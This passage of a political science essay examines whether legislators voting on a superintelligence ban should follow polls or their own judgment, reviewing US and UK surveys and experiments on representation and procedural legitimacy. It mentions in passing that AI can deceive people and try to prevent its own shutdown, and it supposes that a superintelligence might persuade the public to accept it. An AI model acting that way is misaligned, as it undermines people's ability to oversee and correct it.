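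Both groups in the 64% would presumably support a ban today, but they might split if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. If that agreement satisfied all of the 34%, they would join the 16% who already accept development, putting 50% in favor of lifting the ban and 30% against. If it satisfied only half of them, 33% would be in favor and 47% against.

The Future of Life Institute also reported that only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. In its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". Roughly another 11% accepted development through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. When Max Tegmark claims, in a quote used by Hardin, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", he is including that 11%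 and everyone who was undecided.

A year later, in late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked a simpler question. It told 1,000 registered US voters that superintelligent AI would be smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58% opposed companies building it. Mousicos also reported that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The drop from 64% to 58% is not evidence that opposition fell, because the firm changed both the question and the group it surveyed.

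The same month, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar plan. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so some supporters may have wanted only the pause.

British polls have found similar results. In a 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 adults, 60% favored banning "smarter-than-human" AI, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. BGR noted that the campaign group ControlAI commissioned the survey. In an October 2023 YouGov poll, 60% also said public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 73% support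 for a milder proposal, to halt the "quick development" of superintelligence.

Campaign groups paid for much of this polling. A client can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicize, though that doesn't make the figures wrong, and YouGov has its own reputation to protect. Universities and news organizations have mostly asked about the pace of AI in general, and their respondents sound more moderate. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered US adults four options in September. 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that month that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it.

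Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, which have about 5% of the world's people. We can infer little from it about whether humanity as a whole would agree.

### How much the wording matters

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June, is the clearest test of how wording affects support for a ban. Respondents had to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

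| Poll | Who paid for or published it | Stricter option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Never develop it, or only once it is safe | Various | 64% for the two stricter answers |
| Mousicos, 2026 | Bryson Gillette | Oppose companies building it | Support | 58% opposed |
| Slashdot, 2025 | ControlAI | Ban smarter-than-human AI | No ban | 60% for a ban |
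| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The same institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | Ban won 63–17 |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The same institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | Ban lost 21–66 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, and two others | 30% to stop, 47% to slow down |

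A delegate with these results would need to know which bills were available. If the choice were only between Alex Sobel's ban and current law, she would have some reason to vote for the ban. If a licensing bill were also before the House, the same constituents would probably want her to vote for that instead. Whoever decides which proposals reach a vote could therefore determine what a chamber of delegates does, even if voters' opinions stayed the same.

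The AI Policy Institute also asked directly about smarter-than-human AI. 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build it until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. The agree-or-disagree format probably increased the majority, because people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. Someone would also have to decide whether a company had demonstrated control, and two people who agreed with the statement could disagree completely about a particular system.

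Mentioning China can shrink the majority for caution, but the effect depends on how the pollster describes the trade-off. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. When the Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters that strict regulation might let China lead the world in AI, only 43% called light regulation the bigger risk, while 33% chose strict regulation and 23% were not sure. A campaign before a popular vote would presumably use whichever description helped its side.

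### Uncertainty, priorities and party

Many people have no settled opinion. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between a ban and no regulation, 20% were not sure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that a third of US adults did not know whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on AI. In an earlier British survey by Public First, only 21% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, but 40% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to create one.

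AI does not rank high among most voters' concerns. In a May and June survey of 3,008 registered US voters, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in another US survey, although Gizmodo noted that it had risen more in importance than any other issue over the past year. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026), a report for the think tank Third Way, found that voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

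These low rankings weaken the electoral pressure on a legislator. If only 6% of voters treat AI as a top issue, most of her constituents will judge her on something else, even if they oppose her vote on superintelligence. But she can't rely on that for long. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compared AI with abortion. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, voters punished Republicans over abortion far more heavily than earlier polls had suggested.

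Democrats and Republicans differ widely on some questions about AI and hardly at all on others. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, however, the parties were one percentage point apart on whether smarter-than-human AI should be built only after companies can control it.

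NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, also found that support for AI regulation in Britain was broadly similar across the political spectrum. A legislator therefore has less reason than usual to dismiss public caution as the opinion of the other party's voters. That could change if one party adopted a ban as its policy, since many voters take their positions from party leaders.

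Public opinion on some AI questions hardly changed during 2026. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% thought AI was developing too quickly, and AP-NORC later found 64% overall. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September, when it was 53%.

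Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. The overall figure had been 40% in 2023, so the rise mostly reversed an earlier improvement. The biggest recent shift was in views of local data centers, which people could see. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported that opposition to new data centers nearby rose 12 points in a few months, to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable.

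### When a poll amounts to an instruction

Someone who gives an instruction has normally thought about what she is asking for and cares whether she gets it, whereas answering a pollster takes a few seconds and commits the respondent to nothing. People will even answer questions about things that don't exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion.

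Pollsters usually describe superintelligence before asking about it, and the description influences the answers. A respondent who first learns of superintelligence from two paragraphs of text, and must immediately decide whether to ban it, may answer differently after a month of debate. Research on deliberation tests that possibility directly.

The best reply is that a majority can be meaningful even when many of its members are unsure. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that random errors in individual answers tend to cancel out across a large sample, and that collective opinion on American policy was generally stable over decades. Different pollsters keep finding majorities for caution on superintelligence, in two countries and under several wordings, which would not happen if the answers were mostly noise. Errors that respondents share would not cancel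 out, however, and Condorcet's jury theorem has the same limitation.

Voters have told pollsters quite consistently that they don't want companies to develop the most powerful AI without rules, and a delegate could treat that as an instruction. But they have not consistently preferred a ban to strict regulation, so a member who voted for Sobel's bill when a serious licensing bill was available could not justify the vote by the polls alone.

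Mill's exception for "primary notions of right" is harder to apply. The 30% who would never allow superhuman AI may be deeply convinced that humans shouldn't build it, or may not believe that anyone could make it safe. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. Almost half (49.5%) disagreed, so the result is not evidence that most Americans object to AI on principle. However, the question covered AI in general, and people who disagreed could still think it wrong to build superintelligence.

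It is also unclear whether better-informed people would reach a different view. In the 2025 poll, Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 72% rejected developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. Respondents earned points for saying that AI can deceive people and try to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly measured awareness of the dangers. But 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. They know the technology better than most people, but many also earn their living from it.

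### What officials think

There is much less evidence about the legislators who would vote. Researchers surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject. Many felt unprepared to make decisions about AI. They expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, but also hoped for innovation and better infrastructure. A majority supported government oversight. Democrats favored it more consistently than Republicans, though Republican support grew to a majority between the two surveys.

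The local officials' answers resemble the public's in their general support for regulation and in the gap between the parties. The comparison is limited because local officials would not vote on a national ban and the surveys predate the bills by about three years. Pollsters do not seem to have asked members of Congress or the UK Parliament the questions about superintelligence that they asked voters. Without legislators' answers, nobody can measure how far their views differ from the public's.

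Signatures are a poor substitute for a survey of legislators. About 70 of the roughly 1,400 MPs and peers, or around 5%, signed the September letter supporting Sobel's bill, while 60% of British adults told YouGov that they favored a ban. But not signing the letter does not necessarily mean rejecting it. Ministers are bound by the government's position, and other members may support a ban but dislike Sobel's version. An anonymous survey would avoid some of these problems. It could also separate members who think superintelligence is safe from those who think a ban would fail, since both groups vote the same way.

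### The representatives people want

Legislators have long preferred the trustee's role. *The Role of the Representative*, by Heinz Eulau, John Wahlke, William Buchanan and colleagues (1959), drew on interviews that asked state legislators in California, New Jersey, Ohio and Tennessee to describe their job in their own words. Of the 295 whose answers revealed a view of representation, 63% were trustees, 14% were delegates, and 23% were what the researchers called "politicos", who combined the two roles or moved between them as circumstances required.

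The interviews recorded how legislators described their role, and a member who calls herself a trustee may still worry about voters' reactions when she votes before an election. State legislators in the 1950s also had a practical reason to rely on their own judgment, since few could find out what their districts thought about a particular bill. Members can now get that information more easily, so more of them might call themselves delegates if the same interviews were held today.

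Voters disagree about which kind of representative they want. David Barker and Christopher Carman found in *Representing Red and Blue* (2012) that Democrats were more likely to prefer delegates, while Republicans, particularly traditional Christians, were more likely to prefer trustees. A Democratic legislator who authorized superintelligence against her supporters' wishes might therefore offend them both by the decision itself and by relying on her own judgment instead of theirs.

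Self-interest seems to influence these preferences too. Jan Rosset, Nathalie Giger and Julian Bernauer used European survey data in *I the People?* (2017) to argue that people want governments to follow majority opinion more when they stand to gain from it. If so, someone who opposes superintelligence might want a delegate while the polls agree with her and a trustee if they turned against her. A voter whose party had just taken power might also become more willing to trust the government's judgment. Such preferences are a weak basis for choosing a rule that has to work whoever is in the majority.

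Preferences could also depend on the issue. The politicos of the 1950s used their own judgment on some decisions and followed their districts on others, and voters may want the same. A constituent might want a delegate on local data centers, whose effects she can see, and a trustee on tests of a system's behavior, which she can't interpret. No one appears to have asked voters which role they would want their representative to play in a vote on superintelligence.

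The nearest evidence comes from the 2025 poll, in which Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Respondents most often chose international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth overall but first among people who knew least about AI. Given the preference for scientists, a delegate who obeyed her constituents might have to let experts decide, even if the experts then approved a system that those constituents opposed.

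Distrust of politicians may explain part of this. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither US party to do a good job on AI, as Labow reported, and 31% approved of how President Trump was handling it. People who distrust both parties have little reason to want legislators to act as trustees, but they may not trust politicians to read public opinion honestly either.

### How well politicians read opinion

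Even a legislator who wants to act as a delegate can be wrong about what her constituents think. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), surveyed 3,765 US politicians in 2012 and 2014. They asked legislators and candidates for state legislatures to estimate how many of their constituents supported particular policies, covering nine issues in all, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys.

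Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. In an earlier version of the research, which used the 2012 data, the average error was more than 20 percentage points for conservative politicians and several points for liberal ones. Broockman and Skovron suggested that contact from constituents may mislead politicians, since Republican voters had been especially likely to get in touch.

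Jean-Benoit Pilet, Lior Sheffer, Luzia Helfer and colleagues interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most also overestimated how conservative voters were (*Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?*, 2024). In a related study of the same four countries, *Inaccurate Politicians* (2023), Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians often misjudged which side had a majority, and hardly did better than citizens making the same estimates. The politicians also tended to assume that voters shared their own opinions.

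None of this research shows which way legislators would misjudge their constituents' opinions on superintelligence, because caution about AI is not clearly liberal or conservative. A member who finds the technology exciting may assume that her district does too, while one who has just met ControlAI may overestimate the public's alarm. Lobbying by companies could also affect members' estimates. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional staff also misjudged constituents' opinions, and that those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged them more.

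An error of 20 points would be enough to reverse many votes. If 58% of a district opposes superintelligence but its representative thinks only 38% do, she could vote to authorize it, believing that she was following her constituents' wishes. If 82% supported a proposal, the same error would still leave her with an estimate of 62%, and she would correctly conclude that a majority supported it. Delegates are therefore most reliable when opinion is lopsided, and polls on superintelligence are lopsided only on the more general questions.

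A good local poll would correct the mistake. Experiments have examined whether it would also change her vote. The national polls described here can't correct the mistake by themselves. Even the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, which found 81% support for regulatory guardrails in toss-up House districts, reported one figure for all of them combined. A pollster would need about 600 respondents to measure opinion in one district to within four percentage points, and about 260,000 to do the same for all 435 House seats. A cheaper method is to combine a large national survey with census data and estimate each district's opinion statistically, as Broockman and Skovron did for other issues.

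## Experiments on legislators' responsiveness and on public acceptance

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's plans for a budget surplus, including a one-time tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the plans and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Because they were chosen at random, receiving the results probably caused the difference.

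The experiment was small, though, with at most 56 of New Mexico's 112 legislators in each half. If about half the members would vote for a bill anyway, a simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 26 percentage points.

Legislators talk to one another, so some who received no results may have heard about them. Alexander Coppock, a political scientist, reanalyzed the data in 2014 and estimated that the total effect was nearly twice as large after allowing for this. Three colleagues who tried to replicate his work found a coding error, and Coppock (2017), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew the conclusion. His corrected best estimate was that receiving the results lowered a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by 25 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 62.5 points to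 a rise of 17.5. This range comes from his model, so it doesn't refute the original comparison, but it suggests that the size of the effect can't be estimated precisely from one small legislature.

A much larger experiment found almost no effect. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 state legislators to use an online dashboard that estimated opinion in their districts from a 2016 national survey. Only 11% looked at it in the first study and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterward.

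Kalla's dissertation, which opens with the chapter *Are You My Mentor?*, describes the first study in more detail. The study covered 32 states and eight familiar issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. Some legislators could see figures for their own district, while others saw only regional figures, which would have told them little about their constituents. Estimates of district opinion were off by an average of about 18 percentage points among legislators who saw district figures, 16 among those who saw regional figures and 18 among those who saw neither. Yet two-thirds of those surveyed said that polling information would make them more likely to follow their constituents' views than to try to change them.

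That comparison relied on a later survey answered by only about 57 (22%) of the roughly 258 legislators who logged in, and some of the answers came from their staff. The results did not rule out that the district figures reduced legislators' errors by a third.

### Why the two results differ

The New Mexico legislators received poll results about a bill they were about to vote on. Legislators in Kalla and Porter's study had to log in to a website to read about eight general issues, most of which had no vote pending. A legislator probably had no fixed position on a one-time rebate, so a poll could decide her vote, whereas on abortion she would have a public record and a party line to defend. The later study also left less room for improvement, because legislators who had received no new figures already said they would vote with a clear district majority about 81% of the time.

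A vote on superintelligence could resemble either case. Most legislators have no record on the subject yet, so a reliable local poll just before a vote might change many votes. After several years of party conflict over AI, the same poll might change very few. Either way, a campaign group trying to influence members should show them the figures directly, since nine in ten may not click on a link.

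Later work suggests that officials are more open to factual information than Kalla and Porter's work implies. Druckman, Kang and colleagues, in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, found that giving legislators accurate information about the other party reduced their support for such practices. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used field experiments to show that staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion help legislators take positions. But a policy briefing, unlike a poll, informs legislators about the policy rather than about their constituents' opinions. If it persuades a member that superintelligence is safer than her constituents believe, she becomes a better-informed trustee but represents their views less faithfully as a delegate.

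### Telling voters about an unpopular position

A trustee who votes against her district has to tell her constituents, and may expect to lose some of their support. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, tested how voters react to such news with eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state. They first surveyed voters about several current issues. The legislators then wrote to randomly chosen constituents on official letterhead, taking positions that those constituents did not share. A week later, an apparently unrelated telephone survey measured the voters' views on the issues and on their legislator.

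The first experiment involved one legislator and randomly assigned 1,146 voters to receive a letter from him or nothing. Among the 395 whom the researchers reached again, the letter made voters 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on the issue. Voters who had disagreed with him were also more likely to approve of him afterward, though perhaps only because they liked getting a letter.

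The second experiment addressed that possibility by sending every constituent a letter. Seven legislators wrote letters on 17 issues, including the minimum wage and driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants. Some constituents received a letter that took no position, some received one that stated a position with a sentence or two of vague justification, and some received one that stated a position with a full argument. The brief version moved opinion toward the legislator's position by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full argument moved it by about 0.02, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither version made voters who had disagreed with their legislator think less of her.

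The experiment suggests that trustees have less to fear than they suppose, but the result may not hold for votes on superintelligence. Washington University in St. Louis' *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* quotes Butler as expecting even larger effects for better-known officials, such as members of Congress. However, those officials also have opponents who would advertise their votes on superintelligence, and nobody rebutted the letters in the experiment. Broockman and Butler thought that competing messages could change the result, and that voters might react differently on moral issues or on ones they cared about personally.

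Many recipients also didn't learn their legislator's position from the letters. Letters that stated a position raised the share of voters who could identify it by only 11 to 14 percentage points. Broockman and Butler could rule out an average loss of approval greater than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only one recipient in eight learned the position, and nobody else reacted, an average loss of 0.03 would mean a loss of about 0.24 among those who learned it. This calculation is rough, since some voters may have absorbed the message without remembering it a week later. Still, the experiment doesn't rule out a serious backlash among people who know how their legislator voted, and most voters probably would know after a vote to authorize superintelligence.

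### Does it matter whether she explains?

The explanation that Hanna Pitkin would require made no detectable difference in Broockman and Butler's letters, possibly because few people read it. Explanations had more effect in other experiments, in which people had more reason to pay attention. Christian Grose, Neil Malhotra and Robert Van Houweling, in *Explaining Explanations* (2015), studied how constituents judged US senators after a controversial vote and found that an explanation tailored to those who disagreed won some of them over.

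De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that carefully explaining a closed-door decision afterwards can make people much more willing to accept how officials reached it. Letting the public watch the whole process increased acceptance more only when what people saw came close to respectful, rational argument. If members voted on secret evidence, as Alex Sobel's bill would allow, a legislature could therefore keep the details of a dangerous capability secret and still win acceptance by explaining its decision well.

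A captured legislator could send the same persuasive letter as an honest trustee, so an experiment that measures only constituents' approval can't show whether the letter gave the legislator's real reasons.

### Can opinion that follows a legislator instruct her?

The letters also raise a problem for delegates. Suppose 48% of a district's voters favor authorizing superintelligence and 52% are opposed or undecided. If the representative's letter reached everyone and persuaded 6.5% of the second group to favor it, support would rise to 51.4%. She could then commission a poll, find a majority for authorization and say that she was following instructions. If support started at 40%, the same letter would raise it only to 43.9%, which is not enough to overturn a large majority.

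An instruction from constituents limits a legislator only if she can't easily persuade them to give it. Measuring opinion before she announces her position, and again after both sides have campaigned, would help show whose view it is. If a majority opposes authorization both times, she has good evidence that the view is her constituents' own. If the majority changes after they receive only a letter from her stating her position, the later poll provides little evidence of what they would have wanted without her influence.

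It can be reasonable for voters to follow a legislator, since they may assume that she has studied the question and shares their values. Cristina Lafont would accept this kind of deference if the assumption had some basis. In the second experiment it often had very little, because only about 20% of voters in the control group had heard of their legislator, although every letter included a paragraph about her connection to the community.

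Information from other sources can also change opinions. Hill and Huber ran three survey experiments in which they gave people facts and party cues that legislators already have when they vote on a bill. The information materially changed how people said they would vote and made their positions less centrist. They conclude that comparing ordinary poll answers with legislators' votes is a poor way to judge representation. A member who votes against the majority view in a poll on superintelligence may therefore be voting as her constituents would if they had her briefing, or she may only be telling herself so. Researchers could check by giving a sample of her constituents the same briefing and asking how they would vote.

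### Popular votes, representatives and experts

Whether legislators vote against public opinion or the public decides for itself, the losing side has to live with the result. Psychologists who study procedural fairness have long argued that people will accept decisions they dislike if they think the process was fair. *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* (Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, 2012) examined this in small groups. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) later brought together 28 experiments from Sweden and found that the process affects acceptance, but the outcome affects it considerably more.

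In most of these experiments, people imagined a decision about whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. They stated their own preference and then learned that citizens in a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials had decided for or against the ban. In the field experiments, high school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and had to either give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. Each class decided by a randomly assigned method. Afterward, all participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

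The analysis separates two steps. Among adults whom the researchers recruited at Gothenburg's central station, having a referendum instead of a decision by experts raised perceived fairness by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale went with a rise of 0.378 in acceptance. The referendum therefore raised acceptance through perceived fairness by

0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108.

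A slight effect in the other direction brought the total to 0.097. Getting the outcome they preferred raised people's acceptance by 0.397, about four times as much. Across all the experiments, the outcome mattered about twice as much as the procedure.

| Who took part | Direct vote compared with | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults at a railway station | Experts | 0.285 | 0.097 |
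| Teachers and school staff | Experts | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| High school students | Experts | 0.239 | 0.133 |
| Political science students | Experts | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| School classes with real money, two experiments | Experts | 0.213 and 0.273 | 0.039 and −0.040 |
| Adults at a railway station | Elected politicians | 0.093 | 0.011 |

Of the changes in acceptance, only 0.097, 0.133 and 0.175 were statistically significant. When real money was involved, students thought a direct vote was fairer than a decision by experts, but they were no more willing to accept the result. The last row is the closest to a choice between a referendum and a legislature, and the procedure made almost no difference to acceptance there. It also rarely mattered whether experts or elected politicians made the decision.

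A referendum could still leave more people content, because it is more likely to give the majority what it wants. If 60% of the public opposes superintelligence, 40% get their way when a legislature of trustees authorizes it, and 60% when a referendum keeps the ban. Using the 0.397 figure from the railway station case, the extra 20 percentage points of winners would raise average acceptance by about 0.08, compared with 0.011 for the procedure itself. A legislature of delegates that kept the ban would produce the same 0.08 gain. On this evidence, someone who wants a decision that most people will accept has a reason to prefer delegates to trustees, but hardly any reason to prefer a referendum to delegates.

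Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, reached a similar result in two survey experiments. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference. Who makes the decision may still matter. *The Legitimacy of Representation*, a Norwegian survey experiment, found that people were more willing to accept a decision from a group of people like themselves. The public might therefore be less willing to accept decisions from an AI safety panel made up entirely of computer scientists.

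### Turnout, majorities and repeated votes

In *Conditional legitimacy* (2019), Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues asked Norwegians about a hypothetical referendum on joining the European Union. Respondents were more willing for the government to follow the result when turnout was high, when the majority was large and when their own side had won. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would therefore probably question a 51% vote to lift it, but might accept a 51% vote to keep it.

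Esaiasson and colleagues ran nine experiments on finer points of democratic procedure, such as secret ballots and the tone of debate. One varied the turnout in the election that chose the representatives, and two others varied whether instructions bound the representatives. In five of the nine, the change had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the process was. Fewer people may care whether a legislator has a free or an imperative mandate than political theorists would hope.

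Open bias had a different effect in one field experiment, where the experimenters made some classes vote again because the experimenters favored the losing option. Students in those classes thought the process less fair and were less willing to accept the decision. A government that held a second referendum on superintelligence because it disliked the first result could expect the same reaction. It would need to show that something had changed, for instance that new safety tests had answered the objections people raised the first time.

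### Acceptance and moral legitimacy

These decisions were small or imaginary. A Swedish student can easily accept losing a class party, but that tells us little about how she would react if a legislature authorized something she thought might kill her. Most participants were high school students, although the adults gave similar answers. The existing evidence on weightier questions suggests that procedure might matter even less. Linda Skitka and colleagues argue that people with a strong moral conviction about an outcome care little whether the process was fair. Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found in Switzerland and the United States that procedure made no difference when the issue was important to the people affected.

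Even a perfect measure of acceptance would not show whether a decision was morally legitimate, because people can accept a decision for bad reasons. They may not know about the risk or may believe a false explanation, and once superintelligence existed, the system itself might have persuaded them. People can also reject a decision that legislators made fairly and for good reasons. If people accept decisions mainly when they get the outcome they wanted, low acceptance may show only that many people did not get it.

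Suppose a legislature authorizes superintelligence against the wishes of 60% of the public, and a year later 80% say they accept the decision because their incomes have risen. Under the consent argument, the legislature still imposed the risk on people who had refused it. Those people may be less angry now, but their later approval doesn't mean they consented when the risk began.

Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice. If many people reject a ban, some of them may try to build superintelligence in secret, and if many reject an authorization, they may protest or sabotage data centers. A legislature should want to know about either danger before it votes, but it should not treat a likely lack of resistance as proof that it has the right to decide.

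### Testing a vote on superintelligence

An experiment on superintelligence would have to vary how the decision was made independently of what was decided. Some participants would read that legislators had used their own judgment, others that legislators had followed a poll, that the public had voted in a referendum, or that both the legislature and the public had agreed. In each group, half would read that the answer was yes and half that it was no. The researchers would need to record participants' own preferences beforehand, as the Swedish team did, to separate dislike of the procedure from dislike of the result.

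The design should also vary the existing default, because people may find it easier to accept continuing a ban than introducing one. It should vary the chance of disaster and whether a later legislature could reverse the decision. Nobody in the Swedish experiments faced an irreversible loss, and people may care most about who decides when such a loss is possible. The design should also vary turnout, the size of the majority and the legislators' explanation, and some participants should hear an opponent's reply to that explanation.

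Such a study would need many participants because the effects of procedure are small. If acceptance scores typically vary by about a quarter of the scale, researchers would need roughly 1,100 people for each type of decision-maker, or 4,400 for four types, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. Detecting the 0.011 difference between a referendum and elected politicians would take about 8,100 people for each. The researchers should also ask participants again after several months, and ask what they would do about a decision they rejected, since a person can call a decision unacceptable and still obey it.

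Researchers could also run an experiment on legislators by polling every constituency before a vote on a bill such as Sobel's and sending the results to a random half of the 650 MPs. With 325 MPs in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 11 percentage points, much smaller than researchers could reliably detect in New Mexico's legislature. The experiment would work only if the bill reached a vote and the party whips let members vote as they chose.

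## Past votes in which legislators and the public disagreed

Political scientists have compared thousands of legislators' votes on real bills with public opinion. These votes are recorded, and legislators who vote against majority opinion may lose their seats. Participants in experiments rarely have much at stake, though experiments can isolate a single cause.

### How often legislators follow their districts

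For *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963), Miller and Stokes used interviews with US House members, their opponents and their constituents in 116 districts just after the 1958 election. They ranked the members by their votes and the districts by average opinion, then measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was nearly 0.6 on civil rights, about 0.3 on social welfare and −0.09 on foreign policy, which is statistically no different from zero.

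On civil rights, members of Congress voted mainly as they thought their districts wanted, while on social welfare they relied more on their own opinions. On foreign policy, many followed the president's administration, which had information they lacked. Legislators could also follow the executive on superintelligence, because governments employ the people who test the most advanced systems. These patterns can change over time. In *Constituency, Party, and Representation in Congress*, Page, Shapiro and colleagues (1984) used better data from 1978 and found that members represented district opinion closely on social welfare and women's issues, but much less closely on abortion or law and order.

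A correlation between members' positions and opinion in their districts doesn't show how many members voted with their district's majority. Suppose support for lifting a ban on superintelligence is 20% in one district, 30% in another and 40% in a third. If the three members' own support rises in step with their districts', the correlation is perfect, but all three may still vote to lift the ban, against the majority in their districts.

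Congruence, the share of decisions that agree with majority opinion, avoids this problem. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion on 39 policies in every US state and found that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010) examined ten prominent issues and found a match 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if policies were chosen at random. An earlier version of the study, *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy*, found that congruence was about 17 to 19 percent higher in states that allowed citizens to propose laws by initiative.

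These figures describe laws, and legislators are not solely responsible for mismatches between law and public opinion. A governor may have vetoed a popular bill, a court may have struck down a popular law, or the state may not yet have changed an old one. The opinion estimates come from surveys, which usually ask about the idea of a law and leave out its details.

In 23 US states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 such laws with the referendum results in their own districts. Legislators and their constituents, voting on the same text, agreed 66% of the time.

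Agreement depended mostly on whether a legislator's general ideology matched her district's view. She voted with the district's majority 93% of the time when they matched and 28% when they conflicted. Misjudging district opinion can't explain much of this, because legislators whose ideology conflicted with their district's view usually voted against even majorities of more than 70%. In 2000 Alaska's legislature passed a law allowing people to hunt wolves from the air, overriding a ban that voters had approved less than four years before. Voters then rejected the new law in 29 of the 40 House districts.

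Public opinion still had some effect. The table gives Matsusaka's estimates of the chance that a legislator votes for a law.

| District support for the law | Legislator's ideology opposes it | Legislator is in the middle | Legislator's ideology favors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 49% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 61% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 72% | 94% |

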